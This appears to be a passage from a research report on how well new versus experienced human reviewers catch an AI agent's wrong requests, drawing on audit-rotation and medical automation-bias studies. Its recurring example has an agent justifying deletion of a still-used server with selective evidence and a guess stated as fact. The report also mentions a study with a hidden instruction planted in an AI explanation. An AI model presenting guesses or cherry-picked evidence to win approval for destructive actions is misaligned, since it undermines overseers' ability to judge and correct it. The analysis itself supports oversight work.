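P(restatement) = P(misstatement) × P(someone detects it).

Counting restatements as audit failures can make better auditors look worse. If 10% of companies misstate their accounts and auditors detect half of those misstatements, 5% of companies restate. If better auditors detect 70%, 7% of companies restate.

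The ticket company could make the same mistake. Suppose the old reviewer knew accounting's habits well but never checked the agent's standing permissions, ten of which are dangerous. The new reviewer checks permissions routinely and finds six of the ten in the first month, but also approves five harmful requests, where the old reviewer would have approved two. The company's incident list now shows eleven problems instead of the usual two. Only three of the additional nine are the newcomer's fault, and the other six are welcome discoveries. The company needs to record when each bad approval was given, as well as when somebody noticed it.

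The largest US study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), includes 431 cases in which a client changed accounting firms. In the first year after the change, the new auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find that the new auditors' evidence did not support their opinion. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results to unfamiliarity with the client. But they interpret a rise in reported weaknesses after all the partners on an audit changed as a modest benefit of a fresh look. Either explanation could account for the reported weaknesses, so the inspection results are less ambiguous evidence of first-year errors.

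For AI approvals, the balance between the two effects depends on whether a bad decision can be undone. A company that finds a misstatement after three years can correct its accounts and would benefit from finding it five months earlier, but finding the mistake sooner would not bring back orders-2.

### When only the lead partner changes

Most of the rotations Gipper and colleagues studied were much less drastic than a change of firm. Since 2003, US rules have required lead partners to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five, but their firm can keep the client. The researchers used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large accounting firms from 2008 to 2014 to follow 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of which happened at the five-year limit.

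The researchers compared each client with itself over time on many measures of quality, including restatements, warnings that a company might fail, inspection findings, fraud-risk scores, and accruals. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that do not correspond to cash received or paid, and managers can manipulate them most easily. On average, quality did not fall as a partner's tenure lengthened or when a new partner arrived. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a rotation, which fits the idea that new partners find old errors. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of tenure, so the researchers probably did not miss a big effect.

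The researchers found no decline in unusual accruals as partners served longer once they took account of how risky each client was, how its business operated and how long the accounting firm had served it. Their simplest analysis did show a decline, which could be mistaken for learning.

Although quality held steady, total audit hours and the lead partner's own hours were substantially higher in the first year after a rotation and fell as the partner's tenure went on. Partners who had held that rank for a shorter time put in more extra hours at the start. Clients also paid lower fees in the new partner's first year. Gipper and colleagues think that firms worked harder to make up for what the new partner did not know, which would explain why inexperience did not lead to more errors.

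Extra time doesn't always make up for being new to a client. The first-year audits that Bell and colleagues studied also took more hours, yet received lower grades. In those audits the whole firm was new to the client, whereas in a partner rotation the new partner could ask staff who had worked on the audit the year before.

At larger clients, firms seem to have moved some of the new partner's learning to before the handover. In the outgoing partner's final year, total partner hours rose while the lead partner's hours fell. The new partner then needed no significant extra time in the first year. Gipper and colleagues take this as a sign of shadowing, in which an incoming partner works beside the outgoing one before taking over, and they add that planning can start as much as two years ahead. They inferred the practice from time records rather than observing it, but the pattern is hard to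 explain otherwise. At smaller clients they found no sign of shadowing, and new partners did need extra hours. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, describes all this as "costly efforts" to avoid disruption and failed audits.

Disruption grew with the number of new people. When the lead partner and the review partner, who gives the audit a second check, changed together, hours rose more and companies announced more restatements in the first year. Changing the whole firm had larger effects on hours and fees, and only this change produced a clear rise in bad inspection results in the newcomer's first year.

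The sample also contains a clear case of reverse causation. Some partners left before their five years were up. The year before the change looked normal if they left for an ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion. Otherwise, that year had more restatements and more severe inspection findings, which suggests that firms were removing partners after bad audits. Anyone who grouped these unexplained departures with scheduled rotations would misjudge the new partner's effect, because the problems began before the change.

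Gipper and colleagues are cautious about drawing policy conclusions. Firms chose which partner went to which client, so the results are associations. Almost no partner served more than five years, so the study cannot show whether partners would have become less effective by year eight. The five-year limit may keep partners from growing too close to their clients, or this may rarely happen even without a limit.

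### Corrections before publication

A study from China found more benefit in changing the lead partner. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) counted audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get a client to make before it publishes its accounts. Auditors secured more of these corrections in the outgoing partner's last year before a compulsory rotation and in the incoming partner's first year after it.

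An adjustment is more like a reviewer's refusal than a restatement is, because it stops an error before it does harm, so this result is more relevant to AI approvals than many others in auditing. The rise before the handover also resembles what happened with the Argentine loan officers, who began to admit problems when a successor was due. But some of the newcomers' extra corrections may have been unnecessary, as with the new inspectors who reported everything.

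Both studies may be right about their own countries. Auditors of US public companies face lawsuits, annual inspections and close attention from investors, which may keep a partner alert whether or not a successor is coming. Rotation can add more where those pressures are weaker. An internal approval queue at the ticket company has none of those pressures unless the company creates them.

### Looking for reasons to refuse

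Only an experiment can completely remove the problem of troubled clients. *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, by Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, reports one. Participants played a game in pairs over a computer network, one as the manager and the other as the auditor, though the instructions gave the roles neutral names. The manager chose between conservative and aggressive reporting and could send the auditor true or false claims about that choice. The auditor chose between a cheap check and an expensive one. The auditor did better with the cheap check if the manager had reported conservatively, and with the expensive check if the manager had reported aggressively. The manager did better by reporting aggressively if the auditor chose the cheap check, and conservatively if the auditor chose the expensive one. The manager therefore had a motive to lie, and the auditor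 had to decide whether to believe the manager's claims.

The researchers randomly assigned some pairs to stay together and made other auditors rotate. They also had some auditors assess how likely the manager's claim was to be true, and others assess the risk that it was false.

Asking whether a claim is true is logically the same as asking whether it is false, but the effect of rotation reversed depending on which question auditors considered. When they considered whether the claim was true, those in long relationships became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they considered whether it was false, the rotating auditors were too trusting, and those in long relationships did better. Bowlin and colleagues explain this by confidence. In their account, an auditor who has dealt with the same person for a while can think of reasons to believe or doubt a claim, whichever they are looking for,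 more easily than a newcomer can.

The game left out most of what a real auditor learns about a client, such as how its warehouses work or when its customers pay. It therefore isolates the effect of a relationship on trust but probably understates the value of experience. The stakes and the deception were also simpler than in an audit. Still, this is the only evidence here that comes from assigning rotation at random, and the result should worry a company that expects newcomers to be suspicious.

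The experiment also suggests an easier change to try. A typical approval screen shows the agent's reasons for an action and a button to accept it, which leads the reviewer to focus on whether those reasons are good. Before the button becomes active, the ticket company could instead ask the reviewer, "What would break if the agent is wrong about orders-2?" If the experiment's findings carry over, experienced reviewers would gain most from this question because they know enough to answer it. Nobody in the experiment approved an AI's actions, so the company would have to test the idea with seeded errors.

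### One reviewer can be the whole team

The reassuring result about new lead partners depends on how much else stayed the same. In Gipper and colleagues' sample, the average partner had ten years' experience in the job. In the typical audit, the lead partner worked 293 hours, about 4.5% of the total. Staff who could remain from one year to the next did most of the rest, and last year's working papers showed what the team had tested. A second partner checked the result.

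A company that replaces its only AI reviewer replaces its whole review staff at once. Even if the newcomer is a good engineer, the closest comparison is a change of accounting firm, with its lower grades and poorer inspection results. If the newcomer is also new to engineering, as a temporary worker might be, none of the audit studies applies well, because almost all their first-year auditors had trained for years. The evidence therefore probably understates how badly such a newcomer would do.

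A new lead partner could also take more time, which a new reviewer often can't. Suppose an experienced reviewer needs 15 minutes for each of 20 daily requests, and a newcomer needs 25 minutes to check each one equally well. The experienced reviewer would spend five hours a day on reviews, and the newcomer would spend 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the company keeps the quota at 20, the newcomer has to hurry and can't put in the kind of extra time that may have protected audit quality. If it cuts the quota to 12, the newcomer can do the work properly, but somebody else has to review the other eight requests or the agent has to wait.

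## Are inexperienced operators more likely to follow a machine that is wrong?

Researchers, mostly in medicine, have directly tested how newcomers respond when a machine is wrong by giving beginners and veterans the same wrong advice from a computer. The audit studies can't show this because people may respond differently to a machine than to a manager.

In a typical experiment, doctors judge a set of scans with a computer's suggestion beside each one. Most of the suggestions are right, some are deliberately wrong, and the doctors don't know which are which. If a doctor gets 65% of the scans right with no suggestions, 80% when the suggestion is right and 40% when it is wrong, then good advice raises the score by 15 points and bad advice lowers it by 25. The 25-point drop is a better measure of automation bias than the 40-point gap between right and wrong suggestions, which overstates the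 harm because it includes the benefit of good advice. However, not every experiment includes a round without advice.

Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an aviation example of each. The example of commission is a simulated engine fire in 1992, in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an error of omission by letting the plane drift off its planned altitude because the autopilot gave no alarm, even though the altimeter showed the drift.

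Approving the deletion of orders-2 would be an error of commission. If the agent instead asks to copy a backup to another folder and doesn't mention that anyone on the internet can read it, a reviewer who approves without checking the folder's settings makes an error of omission. Reviewers of AI agents face both risks at once, because in every request the agent recommends an action and leaves some information out.

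### Radiologists and false suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on a standard scale that helps determine the patient's next step. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists thought was from an AI system, but the researchers had written it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

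Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81.3% and very experienced ones for 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively. A manager who saw the radiologists work only with correct suggestions would therefore have had little evidence that the very experienced ones were better.

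The veterans did much better than the other groups when given bad advice, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. They averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the North American radiology society whose journal published the study. There were only five veterans, compared with 11 radiologists in each of the other groups, but the 26-point gap between the most and least experienced is still hard to attribute to chance.

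The experiment can't show how much of the fall the advice caused, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions and might have got some of the 12 wrong anyway. People might also treat software differently if it were wrong less than 30% of the time. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* counts simulated reading experiments like this one as weaker evidence than trials in real clinics, and reserves its highest grade for randomised or prospective studies with a proper comparison.

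A smaller study used real software and did include a round without it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. Three readers had at most a year's experience of brain imaging, three were qualified general radiologists and three were specialists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system marking suspicious spots and once without it. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

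Without the AI, the beginners rated the places it would wrongly flag as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings, but with its marks on the screen they did so in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the general radiologists and stayed at 19 for the specialists. The beginners also recommended a further MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 without it. Each group had only three people, so one unusually trusting beginner could have shaped the result. But the pattern agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, where beginners were also the most likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too serious a category.

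Following false alarms is less dangerous than it sounds. In Kim and colleagues' study, beginners found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. If a separate AI warned the ticket company's reviewer about risky requests, a beginner who believed every warning would refuse some harmless requests but also stop a lot of bad ones. But an agent that asks for permission errs the other way, by presenting a dangerous action as safe.

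The closest medical equivalent is a cancer that the AI fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes an experiment in which the typical reader's detection of cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Readers also looked at those images less, so the wrong suggestion seems to have reduced their checking as well as influenced their conclusions. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers would have been easy to mislead in this way, because they assumed that the manufacturer had designed its software to miss nothing and worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked.

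### What beginners lack

Beginners could do badly with wrong advice because they give in to it more readily, or because they would have got the same cases wrong alone. The two causes call for different remedies, since a warning about automation bias doesn't help a person who can't read the scan. The largest experiment that separates them is a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In it, 259 medical students and doctors looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and classified each eardrum as normal, infected or having fluid behind it. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was right about 18 and wrong about three.

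| Clinical experience | Accuracy where the AI was right: alone, then with AI | Accuracy where the AI was wrong: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69%, then 83% | 35%, then 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64%, then 81% | 40%, then 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71%, then 87% | 56%, then 36% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students. But wrong advice lowered their accuracy slightly more, by 20 percentage points (from 56% to 36%) compared with 18 for the students. Hedman and colleagues conclude that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

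Their conclusion rests on a narrower measure. Among cases where someone first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, they divided the number of right answers abandoned by the number kept. The ratio was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, so the students gave up about 58% of their right answers and the veterans about 47%, a modest difference. The students' accuracy with wrong advice would have risen by about 4 points if they had resisted it as well as the veterans, and by about 9 if they had instead started with the veterans' knowledge but given in at the same rate as before.

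In this experiment, participants' lack of knowledge did more damage than their deference to the AI. As a group, they were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted a right answer, they abandoned it 54% of the time, and when it contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 51% of the time. Some of this was inconsistency, because they also abandoned a right answer 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it. The three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the rest, which may have made people readier to accept help. Real errors probably also occur on harder cases, since those a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too.

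In an online study of X-rays of arms and hands, wrong AI advice reduced students' accuracy more than professionals'. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who take X-rays and often give a first opinion on them. The AI was right about only 12 of 21 patients. When it was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students said the AI had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for the professionals.

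The differences in accuracy between these two groups could be due to chance. Each person saw only three patients, often on a phone. The difference in how often they changed their minds is more reliable, and it fits the other results.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a more extreme contrast. They gave 21 clinicians written records of children who might be autistic, and for half the records an AI tool highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so 66.67% of the time. Those percentages come from only about ten decisions, so they are only illustrative. Both groups remained confident whether the tool was right or wrong, so a manager could not have found the mistakes by asking people how sure they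 were.

Even people who know the right answer sometimes follow a machine that is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which trainee doctors classified breast images and then recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. A reviewer at the ticket company might suspect that orders-2 is still in use and approve the deletion all the same. Testing reviewers with seeded errors would reveal this weakness, which a test of their database knowledge would miss.

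### When experience doesn't help

Experienced people have done better in the medical experiments so far, but not always in studies of other settings. Jovchevski and colleagues warn against generalising from the mammography result, and cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The difference may be in the kind of experience. An experienced airline pilot has spent thousands of hours with automation that nearly always worked, and may have learned to stop checking it. The doctors knew their subject but had little or no experience with the software in the experiment. If that explanation is right, the pilots resemble a reviewer who has handled a year of harmless requests, and their mistakes support rotating reviewers.

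Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* comes closest to the ticket company's situation. It studied 154 volunteers from the computer support staff of a large Indian technology company, who fix problems such as lost passwords and faulty servers. The company had written instructions for about 7,000 recurring problems. A new tool read each problem report, listed the instructions most likely to apply and carried out whichever set the worker chose. Each worker tried to solve about four problems by hand and nearly identical ones with the tool.

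The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, and the correct instructions were always on its list. Even so, only workers with roughly four to nine years of experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it. Those with ten years or more did about equally well either way, and those with three years or less did worse with the tool.

Most of the mistakes by both the newest and the most experienced workers came from handing a problem back when the right answer was on the screen, not from trusting the machine too much. In interviews, newer staff said that they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was correct and preferred to do the job by hand. Veterans said that they felt responsible for any damage and didn't trust a short label to describe what would happen. One imagined the instructions bringing down an important server and said that "an inexperienced employee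 will never think like that".

So a novice who can't judge an approval request won't necessarily accept it. Allen and Choudhury suggest that inexperienced workers reject advice when a mistake would be serious and they don't know how reliable the tool is. The workers they studied could also avoid a decision by handing a problem back and dealing with it later. A new reviewer at the ticket company may find it easier to approve, because refusing can feel like holding up a colleague's work. Giving newcomers a simple way to pass a request to someone else might turn some bad approvals into delays.

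The experiment does not measure how well people catch a bad suggestion, which is the reviewer's main task, but one result comes close. Among workers who went ahead with the tool, success rose steadily with experience. These workers had to check details that the tool often got wrong, such as the address of the server to act on. Instructions for deleting a server may be correct except that they name the wrong server, orders-2.

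The strongest evidence against a simple link between experience and good use of AI is a large study of chest X-rays. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 140 radiologists on 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

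This result comes from so many participants that it deserves more weight than the small studies on the average effect of AI. But it is weak evidence about who resists a serious error, because serious errors were so rare. The AI's estimate, on a scale of 0 to 100, was within 20 points of the truth for 176,130 of the judgements analysed and off by more than 80 points for 371. For those 371, seeing the estimate made the radiologists' own answers about 17 points worse.

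The published results do not break the large errors down by experience, so veterans could have had a big advantage there that the results don't show. Suppose that beginners had lost 25 points in the 371 cases and veterans only 10 (these figures are invented). Averaged over all the judgements, the difference between the two groups would be about 0.03 points. That would be too small to notice, since the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4.

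The study is somewhat reassuring about errors of omission. Estimates that were too low did less harm than equally wrong estimates that were too high, and moderately low ones even improved the radiologists' answers. This seems to conflict with the missed cancers reported by AuntMinnie. Radiologists may overestimate disease when they work alone, so that a low estimate happens to correct them. However, Yu, Moehring and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological cause from the pattern.

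### Why average accuracy misleads

There is some evidence that AI helps beginners most, and managers may conclude from this that a beginner with AI can safely replace a veteran. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more. In one, doctors with under five years of experience detected lung nodules about as well as those with ten or more when both had AI.

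Some reports of this kind exaggerate the gain because of how the researchers measured it. A radiologist who has a bad day in the round without AI will probably do better in the next round whatever the AI does. Researchers who pick out the low scorers and measure their improvement on the same scans will wrongly attribute that recovery to the AI. When Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed their data this way, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more. The link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant when they measured the two on separate sets of patients. The problem mainly affects studies that rank people by score, and is less serious for those that group them by years of experience.

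Even a real gain in average accuracy can hide a loss where it matters. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, a person's overall accuracy is

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

The closer *a* is to 1, the less the second part counts. Hedman and colleagues' results supply realistic values. Students with AI got 83% of cases right when the AI was right and 17% when it was wrong. On the same cases, the most experienced doctors working alone got 71% right where the AI was right and 56% where it was wrong. With AI, they got 87% and 36%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 cases for an AI that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time.

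| Who decides | Overall accuracy, AI 99% right | AI errors put right | Overall accuracy, AI 70% right | AI errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with AI | 82.3% | 1.7 of 10 | 63.2% | 51 of 300 |
| Veteran without AI | 70.9% | 5.6 of 10 | 66.5% | 168 of 300 |
| Veteran with AI | 86.5% | 3.6 of 10 | 71.7% | 108 of 300 |
| Someone who always agrees with the AI | 99.0% | 0 of 10 | 70.0% | 0 of 300 |

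When the AI is 99% accurate, the student scores more than 11 points higher overall than the unaided veteran but corrects fewer than a third as many of the AI's errors. When the AI is 70% accurate, its errors are common enough to affect the average, and the veteran scores higher overall and corrects more errors. Their overall scores are equal when the AI is right about 76% of the time.

The last row shows why overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a reviewer. Someone who always agrees with the better AI scores 99%, higher than anyone who thinks about the cases, but catches none of its errors. A hospital may reasonably care about the average, because patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whatever its source. The ticket company, however, pays the reviewer to find the few requests the agent got wrong, and gains nothing when the reviewer approves a safe request that the agent had already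 got right.

Every AI reviewer reads the agent's request, so the fairest comparison for rotation is between the student and the veteran who both have AI. With the better machine, they differ by only 4 points overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, a reviewer would stop three or four at the student's rate and about seven at the veteran's. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic but don't forecast engineers' performance, because reviewers don't choose between three diagnoses. They also hold only if people treat an AI that is right 99% of the time as they treated Hedman and colleagues' invented one, which was right 86% of the time. People who have seen a machine succeed 99 times in a row may well check it less, in which case both would catch fewer errors than the table shows.

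### New to the subject or new to the tool

Most of the medical experiments compare subject experts with people who know less, and nearly all the participants were new to the particular AI. The experiments are therefore good evidence about subject novices but weaker evidence about experts who have never worked with a particular agent. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, records experience with the task and experience with AI tools separately for this reason. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues remembered bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust similar tools.

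Reliance on AI may not rise or fall steadily with general knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to ignore it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the excess levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners who have learned just enough to feel competent.

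A short introduction to AI could therefore take a new reviewer from too little trust to too much. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, and their participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome. Other evidence suggests that general training is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which bad advice from an AI still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy.

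Direct experience of a tool's mistakes should help more, but it may take longer than one session. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 nurses and doctors 21 short cases with an AI recommendation for each. The AI was wrong in 11 of them, and after every decision the participants learned whether it had been right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. They also rejected 16% of the correct recommendations. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses that a doctor would normally make, so lack of subject knowledge may again partly explain the results.

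Rainey and colleagues' participants, students and professionals alike, also lost trust in a bad AI after only three patients, by an average of 0.7 points on a five-point scale. A new reviewer at the ticket company would rarely learn that quickly. If 2% of requests are dangerous and the reviewer sees 20 on the first day, there is a 67% chance that all of them are harmless. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct examples to build trust. Most newcomers to an approval queue would get the same introduction by chance. Showing them some of the agent's past mistakes before they start would give a more accurate first impression.

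The experiments suggest that a database expert who has never seen the agent would be a better choice for the ticket company than a beginner who has taken a course on AI. Subject knowledge helped people resist wrong advice in most of the medical studies, while neither a course in AI nor previous use of AI tools has shown a reliable benefit. But the expert who joined on Monday would not be as well placed as the veteran radiologists, who had the whole mammogram in front of them and needed only to read it correctly, because the request to delete orders-2 leaves out the most important fact.

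## Do newcomers lean harder on the AI's own explanations?

Most of the experiments on wrong advice gave people only a suggestion, such as a category for a mammogram, but an AI agent also gives reasons. The ticket company's agent proposes to delete orders-2 and adds that the server has had no connections for a week, is left over from the migration and costs $400 a month. The claims about connections and cost are true, but the agent is guessing that the server is left over from the migration.

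Unlike an experienced reviewer, a newcomer can't test this explanation against what they know about accounting's monthly report. They look for other evidence, but the screen contains only what the agent put there. The explanation also answers the obvious question of whether anyone needs the server, so they see little reason to keep looking. If they approve, they do so entirely on evidence from the agent they are reviewing. Professionals are in a similar position when they can see only what the agent shows them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what is visible to them.

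An explanation is evidence only if the agent would have written a different one for a dangerous action. Suppose that 2% of deletion requests are dangerous and that the agent writes an equally tidy explanation for safe and dangerous ones. After reading it, the reviewer should still put the chance of danger at 2%. Now suppose the reviewer opens a year of connection records, which show regular use for 90% of the dangerous deletions and 5% of the safe ones. If the records show regular use, the chance of danger rises to

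0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%,

and if they don't, it falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show how a reviewer can feel better informed after reading an explanation without having learned anything about the risk.

### Explanations that a reader can check

Explanations do help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. On hard mazes, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a hard maze.

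*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) concludes, drawing partly on Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), that in general explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. How much effort it takes depends on the reader. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested 96 people on explanations of how a program had identified handwritten digits. People's judgements of whether the program was correct and whether the explanation helped changed sharply when the digits came from Kannada, an Indian script, instead of the familiar 0 to 9.

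For orders-2, "no connections in the past week" is easy to check but doesn't establish that the server is no longer needed. "The migration moved everything off this server" would establish that, but a reviewer new to the system might need an afternoon to confirm it. Naming the server's owner would help that reviewer more than either claim, because one message to accounting would reveal the problem.

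*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a chatbot's explanations made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that experiment opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from the sources' reputation.

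Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. The screen showed the AI's verdict, how certain it was as a percentage, and two documents that opened with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. People could either use the verdict or ask for more research, a choice similar to approving a request or delaying it.

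Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used a wrong verdict. The rates were 39% with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the certainty and 36% with neither. But explanations reduced checking. 83% of people without one opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups that had one.

Warren and colleagues think the reduced checking did little harm because the explanations quoted the documents, which made mismatches easy to spot. They also warn that an explanation built on selected evidence could be very persuasive. The ticket company's agent gives such an explanation, without any intent to deceive, when it cites seven quiet days. The figure matches the log, but the period is too short. Reduced checking would do more harm there because the agent doesn't quote the important fact.

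Only three of the 208 people opened no documents at all, which suggests an easy improvement. Reviewers would probably look at the connection records more often if the approval screen included them instead of a link to them.

### Trained tutors and people from the internet

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experienced and inexperienced people directly, using 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited from an online platform. Everyone took a short training module, then judged how tutors had praised students after a maths problem. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited effort rather than talent.

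Each person judged 20 responses with each of five displays. One display had no AI, and the others showed a verdict from the language model GPT-4, either alone, with written reasoning, with the important words highlighted, or with both. GPT-4 judged 16 of each 20 responses correctly. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer.

| Display | Wrong when the AI was wrong: tutors | Wrong when the AI was wrong: others | Wrong when the AI was right: tutors | Wrong when the AI was right: others |
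|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Written reasoning made people accept more wrong verdicts and reject fewer right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. People also took about 11 seconds per response instead of 6. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error.

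Averaged over all the displays, the people without tutoring experience accepted more wrong verdicts than the tutors did, but the AI's reasoning was not the main reason. When the AI was wrong, the bare verdict raised their error rate by 22 percentage points, and the reasoning added 4 more. For tutors, the verdict added 14 points and the reasoning another 9. The reasoning added less for the inexperienced people because the verdict alone had already persuaded more of them. With written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

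The tutors were experts in a fairly weak sense. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged 70% of the responses correctly, compared with 71% for the others. The gap between the groups therefore reflects how much they deferred to the AI rather than how much they knew, unlike in the Swedish eardrum study, where lack of knowledge played a larger part. In each set, three of the AI's four errors were also cases where it called good praise bad, whereas an agent asking for permission errs by calling a bad action good.

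Even so, the results show what a company would lose by removing the AI's reasoning. If reviewers made errors at these rates on 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, adding reasoning to a bare verdict would lead someone like the tutors to wrongly refuse 49 fewer requests and approve about two more dangerous ones. Someone like the others would wrongly refuse 19 fewer and approve about one more dangerous one. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an agent that tidies log files, but not for one that deletes databases.

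### What a misleading explanation does

People new to AI, rather than to the subject, may be more open to written argument. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Each person made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the reasons for it as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

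When people without AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI disagreed, they switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time after reading its text explanation, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience. When the AI was right and they were wrong, the inexperienced group switched 76.7% of the time, so they were almost as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. Experienced users were a little better at distinguishing the two, but they also ignored about half of the good corrections. The analysis was exploratory and participants rated their own experience, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

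Spillner and colleagues also found that many people hardly read the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them. A reviewer who already expects to approve a request may therefore skim the explanation and miss a reason to reject it.

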